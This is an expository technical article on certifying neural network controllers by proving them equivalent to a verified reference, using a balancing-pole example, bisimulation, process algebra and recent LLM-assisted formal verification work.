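# Certifying a neural controller by proving it equivalent to a verified reference

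## Controllers, feedback loops and what a safety certificate says

A neural controller is a neural network that operates a physical system, such as a drone, an infusion pump or a power converter, by turning measurements into commands. Its makers would like a proof that the system never does harm while the network is in control. Proving this directly is hard because the network's individual numerical weights have no meaning that an engineer could use in an argument. An indirect approach is to prove that the network behaves just like a simpler controller that somebody has already proved safe. Engineers use proofs of this kind for chips and compilers, where both sides of the comparison are exact digital objects. A trained network driving a continuous machine is a harder case, for reasons that take a few ideas from control engineering to explain.

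### Plant, controller and closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The plant's state at any moment is a list of numbers (positions, speeds, temperatures) that is enough to predict what comes next. A model of the plant is a rule f that gives the next state x′ from the current state x and the control input u, so x′ = f(x, u). A controller, or policy, is a function π from the observed state to a control input. The plant and controller form a closed loop when each one's output is the other's input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write this loop as one map, g(x) = f(x, π(x)). Applying g repeatedly produces a sequence of states called a trajectory. The reachable states are those on some trajectory from a given set of starting states, and the unsafe set contains the states that must never occur.

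A plant with a single number for its state is enough to show all of this. Let

x′ = 1.1x + u,

and read x as how far a balancing pole leans from upright, in units chosen so that the pole is lost beyond 1. The safe set is |x| ≤ 1 and every other state is unsafe. With no control (u = 0) the lean grows by a tenth at every step, and a pole that starts at 0.5 is past 1 after eight steps. Now add the controller u = −0.6x, which pushes back in proportion to the lean. This is the reference. The closed loop becomes

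x′ = 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x,

so the lean halves at every step. The safety proof is short. If |x| ≤ 1 now, then |x′| = 0.5|x| ≤ 0.5, which is inside the safe set again, so the same argument applies to the next state and to every state after it. No trajectory that starts in the safe set ever leaves it. Seen as reachable states, the interval from −1 to 1 shrinks to the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, then to half of that, and so on. A set that the loop cannot leave once it is inside is an invariant set, and many proofs over unlimited time work by finding one, since a check of one step then does the work of infinitely many.

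### Proof and testing

A safety certificate is a proof of this sort. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey, bring the known methods for learned policies under one common form: from every initial state in a set I, the controller, running in a given environment, produces only trajectories that meet a specification. For safety, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write that specification as a formula:

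∀s₀ ∈ X₀, ∀t ≥ 0: s_t ∉ S_unsafe.

Whatever state in X₀ the system starts from, and however long it runs, it is never in the unsafe set.

The pole's certificate applies only to starts with |x| ≤ 1 and to the plant as modelled, in which the lean grows by a factor of 1.1 per step without control. If the real pole's lean grew by a factor of 1.7, the same controller would give x′ = 1.1x and the pole would fall, even though the proof would still be correct for the modelled pole.

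Testing runs the system from many starting states and looks for failures. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, explain that the system counts as safe if an adequate search finds no failure. Work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how far this can fall short of a proof. ACAS Xu picks its turn advisories from a very large lookup table, and engineers have trained neural networks to replace the table. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with the networks choosing the advisories. When both aircraft were at the same height, a batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When the height difference was closing during the encounter, the average was 0.07, so nearly every batch contained no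 near-collisions.

Bak and Tran ran these simulations as a comparison for their main method, which works backwards from the collision states to compute which earlier states could lead there. This backward search usually found a genuine counterexample within a minute. In one, the drone was flying at 964 feet per second, while the fastest drone among the failures that random simulation found with a closing height difference was flying at 343. The backward search can also prove safety, and for drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second it ruled out every collision after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. That proof assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight, and it covers a modified controller that rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network.

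### A trained network in the loop

Many of these controllers are ReLU networks. A unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs either that sum or zero, whichever is larger: ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Layers of such units make a function that is piecewise linear, with a bend wherever some unit switches on or off. For the pole two units are enough, because −0.6·ReLU(x) + 0.6·ReLU(−x) equals −0.6x everywhere. Training seldom lands on such round weights, though. Suppose it stopped at

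N(x) = −0.59·ReLU(x) + 0.61·ReLU(−x).

This network outputs −0.59 at x = 1, where the reference outputs −0.6, and 0.61 at x = −1, where the reference outputs 0.6.

The weights can come from reinforcement learning, in which the training program runs the policy in a simulator or on the machine, scores what happens with a numerical reward, and adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. Nobody supplies correct answers, and the finished policy need not resemble any existing controller. Imitation learning starts from an expert, which may be a person, a table or a model predictive controller (an algorithm that solves an optimisation problem over a predicted stretch of the future at every step). Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use the term for learning from recorded demonstrations with no further access to the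 expert or the plant. They call the simplest version, fitting the network to the expert's pairs of state and input, "behavior cloning". Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, fitted their network to the scores in the ACAS Xu table, with an extra penalty on errors that might change which advisory scores best. Imitation learning suits an equivalence proof because the reference exists before the network does.

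Comparing two controllers takes a measure of size and a measure of steepness. A norm, written ‖·‖, gives the size of a list of numbers. The Euclidean norm of (3, 4) is √(9 + 16) = 5, the maximum norm is 4, and for a single number both are the absolute value. A Lipschitz constant L of a function h bounds how fast its output can change: ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. For the reference, |−0.6x + 0.6y| = 0.6|x − y|, so L = 0.6. For the network N, L = 0.61, the size of the slope on its steeper side. These constants let us reason about states that nobody has sampled. If a network with L = 0.61 agreed with the reference at one state, then at a state 0.1 away the two could differ by at most (0.61 + 0.6) × 0.1 = 0.121. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses the network's Lipschitz properties to work out how to lay out the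 training data so that the error against the imitated controller stays within a chosen limit.

Marzari and colleagues group methods for verifying networks like N by time span. Step-wise verification checks whether the network outputs a forbidden command anywhere in a given region of states, without modeling the plant. Tools for this are the most mature, even though the problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks and the worst-case running time grows exponentially. They compute bounds on the network's output over the region. Li and colleagues use the toy function ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 to show how a network breaks down into elementary operations, which can be bounded one at a time. If x is between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, the ReLU output is between 0 and 1, and the result is between 3 and 4. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, gets tighter bounds by carrying linear functions of the input through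 the network instead of plain numbers, and by splitting the region wherever the bounds are too loose.

The pole example shows why the refinement matters. Over the safe set, 1.1x lies between −1.1 and 1.1 and N(x) between −0.59 and 0.61, so plain intervals put the next state between −1.69 and 1.71, which is too wide to prove safety. But the network is linear on each side of zero, so splitting the region there gives a next state of 0.51x on the right and 0.49x on the left. The next state therefore lies between −0.49 and 0.51, which proves the pole is safe. The first bound was loose because it treated the plant and network as independent, although both depend on the same x.

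Verification over many steps has to include the plant, and the slack in one step's bounds carries over into the next. Marzari and colleagues note that the bounds grow more conservative with the time horizon, that no standard benchmarks exist for this kind of verification, and that most methods assume known or closely approximated dynamics. Manganaris and colleagues report that methods that propagate sets of states forward through the loop have succeeded mostly in small simulated settings, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. A barrier function or a Lyapunov function can serve the role of the invariant set and avoid unrolling the loop. A barrier function has opposite signs on safe and unsafe states, and its value never crosses zero along a safe trajectory. A Lyapunov function decreases at every step until the system comes to rest. For the pole, |x| − 1 works as a barrier function and |x|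 as a Lyapunov function. For a large plant with a network in the loop, somebody has to find such a function, and it is often a second trained network that also needs verifying.

### Why go through a reference

A verified reference already has a known invariant set. For the pole, the reference is a single number, −0.6. If the network can be shown to be close enough to the reference, nobody has to find a new invariant for the loop that contains the network. The remaining task is largely to compare two functions on the same states, which is much closer to what step-wise tools can handle. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery controller, divides the verification in a related way, between a property of the network that an automatic verifier can check and a separate proof in a formal system. The paper's reason is that checking a network in isolation cannot show that the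 loop stays safe over time.

The usual reason for running a network instead of the reference is speed. According to the survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a network may replace a predictive controller that performs well enough but is too slow to compute. In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026) used imitation to raise the control rate for a pendulum on a rotating arm from 1.4 to 1,000 commands per second, but they warn that naive imitation does not guarantee the constraints that the original controller enforced. On the small balancing robot of *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025), the on-board network needs less than 300 microseconds for a command, while the optimiser needs several hundred milliseconds on a desktop processor. The gain was smaller in *Enhanced Imitation Learning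 of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026), where the network took 5.3 microseconds and the predictive controller 7.2.

Julian and colleagues used a neural network for ACAS Xu to save memory. The original table took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics, while the network that replaced it took up 2.4 megabytes. In simulation, the network did better than the table on most measures because it smoothed out artefacts of the table's grid. Although this improvement is welcome in an aircraft, it is a problem for an equivalence proof, because a network that outperforms its reference is not equivalent to it.

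The memory argument has since weakened. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) stored the advisories of each 944-megabyte table exactly in 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, using a kind of compressed decision tree. The networks for one table take about 0.5 megabytes, but the five they tested matched the table on only 57 to 70 per cent of the states that call for a manoeuvre. The exact copy was also faster on average on every embedded board they tried. Where such a copy is enough, there is little reason to certify a network. But the copy stores only the winning advisory, and ACAS Xu also needs the scores behind it when there is more than one intruder, so the networks still have a use.

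Boniol and colleagues also checked the tables against ten properties that earlier researchers had written for the networks, and four of the ten fail on at least one table. A perfect copy of those tables would have the same failures. An equivalence proof shows only that the controller behaves like its reference, so the reference needs its own safety proof, even if it is the official version.

The pole's reference controller has a safety certificate. If N(x) equaled −0.6x at every state in the safe set, the two loops would pass through the same states and the halving proof would cover both. Bisimulation, a computer science term for two systems that can match each other step for step, extends this argument to systems with very different internal states. With the weights −0.59 and 0.61, N(x) differs from −0.6x at every state except zero, yet the network still keeps the pole up.

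## How an equivalence proof carries safety from a reference to an implementation

To compare two systems, computer scientists describe both as transition systems. A transition system has a set of states, one of them initial, and a set of steps. Each step leads from one state to another and has a label, which can stand for a command, a disturbance or a message. Fokkink and Pang, in *Cones and Foci for Protocol Verification Revisited*, write s –a→ s′ when state s can become state s′ through the action a. A state may have two steps with the same label, so a model can leave an outcome open, such as which way a gust of wind pushes a pole. For a safety proof, each state also has an observation, which is the part of the state that an outsider can see and that the safety requirement refers to. The balancing pole with its reference controller has a single step from each state x to 0.5x, and the observation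 is x itself.

### Matching step for step

Let R be a set of pairs (s, t), where s is a state of the implementation and t a state of the reference. R is a simulation if every pair in it meets two conditions:

- s and t have equal observations;
- for every step s –a→ s′ there is a step t –a→ t′ such that (s′, t′) is also in R.

R is a bisimulation if every pair also meets the second condition with the roles swapped:

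- for every step t –a→ t′ there is a step s –a→ s′ such that (s′, t′) is also in R.

The reference simulates the implementation if some simulation contains the pair of initial states. The two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation contains that pair.

A coarse version of the pole is small enough to check by hand. The reference has two states, U (upright) and L (leaning). A gust takes U to L and leaves L where it is, and a calm moment takes either state to U. The implementation also records the side, so it has three states: u is upright, while l and r lean to the left and right. An outsider sees only "upright" or "leaning". A gust can take u to l or to r, and it throws a leaning pole over to the other side. A calm moment takes every state to u. Let R contain (u, U), (l, L) and (r, L). The observations agree in each pair, and these are the steps:

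| Pair | Label | Implementation | Reference | New pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u, U) | calm | u → u | U → U | (u, U) |
| (u, U) | gust | u → l | U → L | (l, L) |
| (u, U) | gust | u → r | U → L | (r, L) |
| (l, L) | calm | l → u | L → U | (u, U) |
| (l, L) | gust | l → r | L → L | (r, L) |
| (r, L) | calm | r → u | L → U | (u, U) |
| (r, L) | gust | r → l | L → L | (l, L) |

Every step that either system can take from a pair in R appears in some row, and every row ends in a pair in R, so R is a bisimulation.

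Seven rows are enough for runs of any length. The systems start in (u, U), a pair in R. Whatever the implementation does first, some row lists an answer by the reference that has the same label and leaves the two systems in a pair from R, so the same table covers every later step. By induction, the reference can match any run of the implementation and show the same observations throughout. The reference has no state that an outsider would see as "lost", so the implementation never reaches one. This is the invariant-set argument again, with R as an invariant set for the two systems running side by side.

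If the implementation has a fault, so that a gust in state r takes it to a new state f that an outsider sees as "lost", the pair (r, L) fails the check, because a gust in L leads only to L. No other choice of R helps, since only the step from U to L can match the step from u to r, so any R must contain (r, L). The failed check also shows that two gusts in a row break the implementation.

When a system has infinitely many states, we can check R with algebra instead of a table. Suppose the pole controller's software stores the lean x in tenths, as y = 10x. Its loop is then y′ = 0.5y, and an outside observer reads y/10. Let R contain every pair (y, x) with y = 10x. The observations agree because both are x, and y′ = 0.5 · 10x = 10 · 0.5x = 10x′, so the next pair is also in R. For finite systems, a computer can search for R automatically. It groups states with equal observations, then splits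 a group whenever two of its members have steps into different groups. When no group can be split further, states in the same group are bisimilar. The running time is polynomial in the size of the systems.

### Weaker relations

A proof that nothing bad happens needs less than a bisimulation. Call the sequence of labels and observations along a run a trace. Then each of these statements implies the next:

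1. The implementation and the reference are bisimilar.
2. The reference simulates the implementation.
3. Every trace of the implementation is a trace of the reference.
4. Every observation that the implementation can reach, the reference can reach.

Statement 4 is already enough to transfer safety from the reference to the implementation, as long as the observations show whether a state is unsafe. The converses of the implications are all false, and three small machines show what the weaker statements fail to guarantee.

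Suppose an infusion pump accepts "start" and then "stop", and a faulty copy sometimes jams on "start", so that it keeps running and accepts no further commands. The good pump simulates the faulty one because it can match every step the faulty one takes, and a jammed pump takes none. But the two are not bisimilar, since the good pump can stop from the matching state and the jammed one cannot. Simulation therefore allows an implementation to lack behaviour that its reference has, including the ability to stop.

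Two systems can have the same traces even when one cannot simulate the other. Suppose a reference makes a hidden choice at "start" to accept only "stop" or only "faster" next, while an implementation accepts either. Both have the same traces, but the reference cannot simulate the implementation, because after "start" it can accept only one of the two. Reachability is weaker still, because it ignores order. For example, a traffic light that goes from green to red to amber reaches the same three colours as a normal one.

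The pole's loop has exactly one step from every state, and for such systems bisimilarity, simulation and trace inclusion are equivalent, while reachability is weaker. If the pole may start anywhere between −1 and 1, the loop with the network N and the loop with the reference both reach exactly the states between −1 and 1, so statement 4 is true of N. But from a start at 1, the reference takes the pole to 0.5 and N takes it to 0.51, so statements 1 to 3 are false. Statement 4 doesn't help the indirect method, because proving it for N requires computing the reachable set of the loop that contains the network, which is the direct verification problem that using a reference was supposed to avoid.

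Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner found a logic that can express the differences bisimulation detects. Its formulas are built from "true" and statements about the present observation, using "not", "and" and ⟨a⟩φ, which means that some a-step leads to a state where φ holds. For example, ⟨start⟩¬⟨stop⟩true ("it is possible to start and then be unable to stop") is true of the faulty pump and false of the good one. If every state has only finitely many steps under each label, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas. A proof of bisimilarity then carries over every property that the logic can express, and if two states are not bisimilar, there is a formula an engineer can read that explains why.

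### The alternating bit protocol

For systems with many parts, process algebra uses calculation instead of lists of pairs. Groote and Reniers (2001), in *Algebraic Process Verification*, date its beginnings to around 1980, when computer scientists needed a theory of programs, including control systems, that keep exchanging information with their surroundings. A system is a term built from actions. The term x·y means x followed by y, x + y is a choice, and x ∥ y runs both in parallel. The constant δ is deadlock, a process that can do nothing. Axioms such as x + y = y + x, x + x = x and (x + y)·z = x·z + y·z equate terms that behave alike. Process algebra deliberately omits the axiom z·(x + y) = z·x + z·y because it would equate the machine that makes a hidden choice at "start" with the one that keeps both options.

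In 1984 Bergstra and Klop, in *Verification of an alternating bit protocol by means of process algebra*, used such axioms to prove a small communication protocol correct. The protocol has to move messages from port 1 to port 2 over lines that sometimes garble them. Its specification, which acts as the reference, is one equation:

T* = Σ r₁(d)·w₂(d)·T*

Here r₁(d) means reading message d at port 1, w₂(d) means writing it at port 2, and Σ is a choice over all possible messages d. This is a one-message buffer that reads a message, writes it, and starts again.

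The implementation has four parts. The sender S reads a message, attaches a bit (0 for the first message, 1 for the second, then 0 again) and puts the result into channel K at port 3. It repeats this until an acknowledgement with the same bit comes back at port 5. The receiver R takes frames from K at port 4. If a frame has the bit that R is waiting for, R writes the message at port 2 and sends that bit back through channel L, which runs from port 6 to port 5. If the frame is garbled or has the old bit, R just acknowledges the old bit again. Each channel makes a choice that no other part can influence:

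K = Σ r₃(f)·(j·w₄(f) + j·w₄(e))·K

So K reads a frame f, and after an internal event j it delivers either f or the error value e. The whole protocol is

T = τ_I(∂_H(S ∥ K ∥ R ∥ L)).

The operator ∂_H blocks any read or write at ports 3 to 6 that happens alone, so the parts can use these ports only by communicating with each other. Each communication appears as an internal action i. The operator τ_I then hides the actions i and j by renaming them to τ, the silent step. The goal is to prove that T = T*.

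Bergstra and Klop begin by unrolling the parallel composition. Four parts allow ten kinds of first move, four by a single part and six by a pair, but in every situation that comes up at most two of the ten survive ∂_H. The tangle therefore reduces to a few equations. Let G be the protocol just after it has read d. Then

G = i·(j·i·i·j·i·G + j·i·Z).

The frame enters K, which either delivers it or passes on an error. If K passes on an error, the receiver sends its old acknowledgement into L. L may deliver the old bit or garble it, but both results are useless to the sender, which reacts to them in the same way and returns to G, so the axiom x + x = x merges the two cases. If K delivers the frame, the protocol reaches Z, where it is about to write d at port 2.

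G can repeat its six internal steps indefinitely. To remove this loop, Bergstra and Klop apply a rule that they credit to C.J. Koomen of Philips Research. In its simplest case, if X = i·X + a and i is an internal action, then τ_I(X) = τ·a. This means that a process that can always either repeat i or do a will, once i is hidden, do a after some silent delay. For the protocol, the rule gives τ_I(G) = τ·τ_I(Z), after another axiom, x·τ = x, removes the extra silent steps. The same rule removes a similar loop on the way back, in which acknowledgements are lost and the sender repeats a message that the receiver has already written. One round therefore reduces to r₁(d)·w₂(d), followed by a round with the other bit.

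After two rounds the bit returns to its old value, so T satisfies an equation in which it reads and writes one message, reads and writes another, and continues as T. The buffer T* satisfies the same equation. A recursive equation has at most one solution if an action comes before every occurrence of the unknown on the right-hand side, so T = T*. The condition is needed because every process satisfies X = X, which contains no action. This uniqueness principle serves the same purpose as the induction over R above, since it lets one finite equation cover a run that never ends.

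Koomen's rule assumes that the physical channel will not produce errors forever. Fokkink and Pang give the usual justification, that the chance of infinitely many failures in a row is zero. This is reasonable for noise but false for a cut cable. If the cable is cut, the protocol stops delivering messages, but it never delivers a wrong message or the same one twice. So the "nothing bad happens" half of the result holds without the rule, and only the promise of delivery depends on it. But for a controller waiting for a sensor reading, a missing message may itself be the safety failure. The equality also puts no limit on the number of retries. T* has no measure of time, so it treats a message that gets through on the millionth attempt the same as one that gets through on the first.

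### Putting the buffer in place of the protocol

Since T = T*, an engineer analysing a larger system can replace the protocol with the buffer. This step requires the equivalence to be a congruence, meaning that if P and Q are equivalent, then any system containing P is equivalent to the same system with Q in its place. In *Two Simple Protocols*, Vaandrager explains that hiding a component's internal steps reduces its number of states, and that using the smaller version makes it possible to verify a large system layer by layer.

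Safety carries over from a reference controller to a neural one in the same way, with the plant as the surrounding system. If N(x) = π(x) for every state x, then f(x, N(x)) = f(x, π(x)) for any plant f.

An equivalence that allows for silent steps may not be a congruence. The definition of bisimulation given earlier is too strict for the protocol, which takes many silent steps where the buffer takes none. Fokkink and Pang therefore use branching bisimulation. Under it, a silent step needs no matching step if the new state still matches the old partner. Any other step may be matched after some silent steps, provided the partner still matches once those steps are over. This makes τ·stop and stop equivalent. But adding the same alternative to both breaks the equivalence: τ·stop + faster is not equivalent to stop + faster, because the silent step can remove the option to go faster before anyone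 has chosen. Groote and Reniers use rooted branching bisimilarity, which is a congruence. It requires a silent step at the very beginning to be matched by a silent step.

### From behaviour to conditions on data

Bergstra and Klop's calculation fits on a few pages because the protocol is tiny. Groote and Reniers warn that the axioms are so elementary that finding a particular proof can be "an immense task". Generating all the states by computer often fails too. Fokkink and Pang point out that the state space may be too large or infinite, and that a generated state space covers only one choice of network and message set.

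Groote and Springintveld (1995), in *Focus Points and Convergent Process Operators*, showed how to reduce such proofs to routine facts about data. They observed that implementations tend to take internal steps towards a state where they are ready to interact with the outside world. They call such a state a focus point, and the states that lead to it by internal steps form its cone. A function φ maps each implementation state to the corresponding specification state, and all states in a cone map to the same specification state.

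A simpler link than the alternating bit protocol shows the method at work. It has a state "empty", and for each message d the states "held(d)" and "arrived(d)". It reads d and goes from empty to held(d). There it can lose the message and stay in held(d), ready to try again, or deliver it and go to arrived(d). From arrived(d) it writes d and is empty again. The specification is the one-message buffer, with states "empty" and "full(d)". Let φ send held(d) and arrived(d) both to full(d), and choose empty and arrived(d) as focus points. Fokkink and Pang's version has five conditions:

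| Condition | In the link |
|---|---|
| An internal step leaves the image under φ unchanged | Losing and delivering both start and end at the image full(d) |
| If the implementation can take an external action, so can its image | The link reads when empty and writes in arrived(d); the buffer reads when empty and writes when full |
| At a focus point, the implementation can do whatever its image can | True of empty and of arrived(d); held(d) is exempt |
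| The two actions carry the same data | Both write d |
| The two actions lead to states that φ still matches | Reading leads to held(d), with image full(d); writing leads to empty |

Every state must also be able to reach a focus point by internal steps, and held(d) does so with one delivery. The link and the buffer are therefore branching bisimilar for any set of messages, even an infinite one. Each condition concerns a single step and a few data values, and needs to hold only in states that can occur, which the prover describes by an invariant. The pole with its lean in tenths follows the same pattern, with φ(y) = y/10 and no internal steps.

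Groote and Springintveld's original method needed extra work when internal steps could go on forever, as with the repeated losses here. The prover had to separate the internal steps that make progress from those that do not, and then apply the fairness rule. Fokkink and Pang removed this extra work by letting the prover choose the focus points freely. Their theorem still relies on fairness, because it requires only that a path to a focus point exists and assumes that the system eventually takes it.

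### Cheaper proofs about ordinary software

Full proofs about real programs used to take far more work than writing the programs. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, recall that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The effort required dropped sharply in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

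As Lim and colleagues explain, the procedure starts with fuzz harnesses, small test programs that many libraries already include, which feed the library random bytes to see whether it crashes. A tool compiles the library and one harness into a single RISC-V program, and combines it with formal models of the processor and of Linux to produce a theorem. Claude then writes a proof in the language of Rocq, a proof checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that this arrangement suits language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up. The proofs are far too long for people to review, at about 600,000 lines for one program and some 180 million in all, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

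For each of 239 harnesses, the theorem is that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no memory-safety violation or failed assertion. This holds whatever the modelled operating system returns and however it lays out memory. Each program has a single thread and includes all its libraries in one file. Claude found hundreds of genuine bugs and patched the affected libraries before the proof, so in those cases the theorem applies to the patched version.

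Most of these theorems concern a single program and don't compare it with another, so they are not equivalence proofs. Some come close. For example, if a harness compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that nothing has changed, a proof that the harness never fails also proves that the round trip returns the original. OpenNET reports two results closer to the method discussed here. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format meets the published standard, and that a new interpreter for part of Python conforms to a formal description of Python's behavior.

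RISC-V is comparatively easy to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes the same kind of end-to-end proof for a program on x86, which is harder to model and much more common. Leip works on compiled code because the compiler then no longer has to be free of bugs.

### What the proofs take for granted

As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on what lies outside them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has moved to the specification, the model and the assumptions. An equivalence proof depends on four such things.

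The reference has to be right, because a proof can succeed against a poor one. Lim and colleagues give the example of a small library that reads a stream in pieces but limits each read to the stream's total length instead of the length that remains. Two reads of 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream run 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so the pipeline proves that it never crashes, and the bug remains. They propose harnesses that turn their input into every legal sequence of calls, and have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges, because proofs about them are harder. The one-message buffer is a safer reference, since anyone can read its single equation and see what behavior it specifies. A lookup table for aircraft advisories is not so easy to read, and Boniol and colleagues found properties that fail in the official ACAS Xu tables.

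The observations have to include everything that matters for safety. Vaandrager remarks that process algebra does not distinguish a labourer assembling bicycle pumps from a robot doing the same job, unless the specification mentions things like tiredness before the weekend. For the pole, the only observation is its lean at each step. A controller that produced the right average push by driving its motor violently back and forth between steps would be bisimilar to the reference until the motor burned out. Delay is a more common omission, and the alternating bit proof leaves it out entirely.

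A proof about a model applies to the real machine only if the model matches it. In a second protocol in Vaandrager's paper, the sender repeats a message if no acknowledgement arrives before a timer goes off. If the timer goes off too early, an old acknowledgement can be mistaken for a new one, and a message can be lost without being resent. Vaandrager excludes this by giving the timer the lowest priority, so that in the model it goes off only when nothing else can happen. A real timer goes off after a set time, and somebody has to make sure that this time is long enough. Models of processors can also be wrong in small ways. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) presents a formal model of that processor design with 131 machine-checked lemmas about its instructions, but the official test programs were still needed to catch misreadings of the specification. For Python, OpenNET reports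 that its results agreed with those of the standard interpreter on 99.95 per cent of 1.7 million random programs, with known edge cases making up the rest. These tests are strong evidence, but not proof, that the formal description fits Python.

The equality must also be exact. In all these proofs the labels, messages and observations are symbols, and two symbols are either the same or different. This works well for bytes and bits, but a controller's output is a number. Under the definition of bisimulation, the gap of 0.01 between the network N and the reference at x = 1 breaks the bisimulation just as a gap of 600 would.

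## Why a trained policy is almost never exactly equivalent to its reference

The network N differs from its reference by 0.01 because training stopped at slightly wrong weights. A neural controller can also differ from its reference because the reference is discontinuous, because the two receive different inputs, or because the processor rounds its numbers. These causes need different remedies. Continuous states alone do not prevent exact equivalence, since computer scientists have known exact bisimulations of continuous systems for decades.

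### Continuous states are not the obstacle

Suppose an infusion pump can sound a reminder once its clock has reached one minute, and sounding it resets the clock. The clock can show any real number, so the pump has infinitely many states, but its program only checks whether the clock has reached 1. This divides the clock values into two groups, those below 1 and the rest. If a step labelled "time passes" doesn't record how much time, any two values in the same group can match each other's steps. For example, from either 0.3 or 0.7, the clock can advance a little and stay below 1, or advance further and pass it. The pump is therefore exactly bisimilar to a machine with two states, "waiting" and "ready".

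Such a pump is a timed automaton, a finite program with clocks that it can reset and compare with whole numbers. With several clocks, the grouping must also depend on which clock will reach its next whole number first, but there are still finitely many groups.

Timed automata are a simple case of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes. Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (2000), in *Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems*, survey the hybrid systems that have an exact finite counterpart. Either the continuous motion must be simple, as with clocks, or the switching must be. Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry (2000), in *O-Minimal Hybrid Systems*, proved that a system with simple switching always has a finite bisimulation, even if it follows complicated curves, provided it meets two conditions. Every switch must reset the continuous variables without regard to their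 old values, and any set of real numbers defined by the formulas for the curves must consist of finitely many points and intervals. Exact results are still being published. *Deciding the synthesis problem for hybrid games through bisimulation* (2024) matches games whose variables change at piecewise constant rates with games that use only clocks.

Suppose an outsider sees only whether the pole is safe or lost. If x′ = 0.5x held for every lean, a pole at 1.5 would be safe again after one step, a pole at 3 after two, a pole at 6 after three, and so on without limit, so no finite grouping could match them step for step. *Bisimulation Learning* (2024) handles systems like this with a relation that ignores how long an observation lasts, which puts all the lost leans in one group.

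The match is even easier inside the safe set. Let R contain every pair (x, y) of leans between −1 and 1, with x in the reference's loop and y in the loop with N. Both leans are observed as safe, and both stay between −1 and 1 after one step, so R is an exact bisimulation. But checking R requires proving directly that N is safe, just as comparing reachable states did. The reference is useful only if the observation includes more of the state, so from here on the observation is again the lean itself.

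### Equality at every reachable state

The pole's loops have at most one possible next step from each state, so two of them are bisimilar exactly when their traces are equal. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, state this as a theorem for all deterministic systems.

Start both loops at x₀. After one step the reference's loop is at f(x₀, π(x₀)) and the network's loop is at f(x₀, N(x₀)). The observations are equal only if these are the same state. If they are, the same reasoning applies to the next step. So the loops are bisimilar exactly when

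f(x, N(x)) = f(x, π(x))

at every state x that the reference's loop reaches. For the pole, 1.1x + N(x) = 1.1x − 0.6x, and therefore N(x) = −0.6x. The relation between two dynamical systems has collapsed into an equation between two functions. In a protocol, the parts can take different internal routes to the same result. A controller that sends a command at every step leaves no such room.

The equation permits two kinds of difference. The network may output anything at states the loop never reaches, and it may output a different command if both commands have the same effect on the plant. Suppose the pole's motor can push no harder than 0.3. From a lean of 1, the reference and N both command more than that at each of the first three steps, so the motor pushes 0.3 each time and both poles go through leans of 0.8, 0.58 and 0.338. At 0.338 the reference commands a push of 0.203 and N commands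 0.199. The motor can deliver both, so the poles reach different leans at the next step.

Training on samples is unlikely to produce exact equality. The two-unit network −a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x) equals the reference only if a and b are both exactly 0.6, which is one point in the plane of possible weights. A larger network can match the reference with many different weights, but these still form only a thin surface in the space of all its weights. If training stops when the average error is small, nothing requires the final weights to be on that surface.

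Even a perfect score on the samples would not be enough. Suppose the training data contain the reference's command at every multiple of 0.1, and the network computes

−0.6x + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.6).

The last three terms make a small tent between 0.5 and 0.6 and cancel everywhere else. The training error is zero, but at x = 0.55 the command is wrong by 0.05. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (2025) describes a method that addresses this problem. A program fits a grouping of states to sampled steps, and then a solver tries to prove that the grouping is a bisimulation over the whole state space and sends back any counterexample for another round of fitting.

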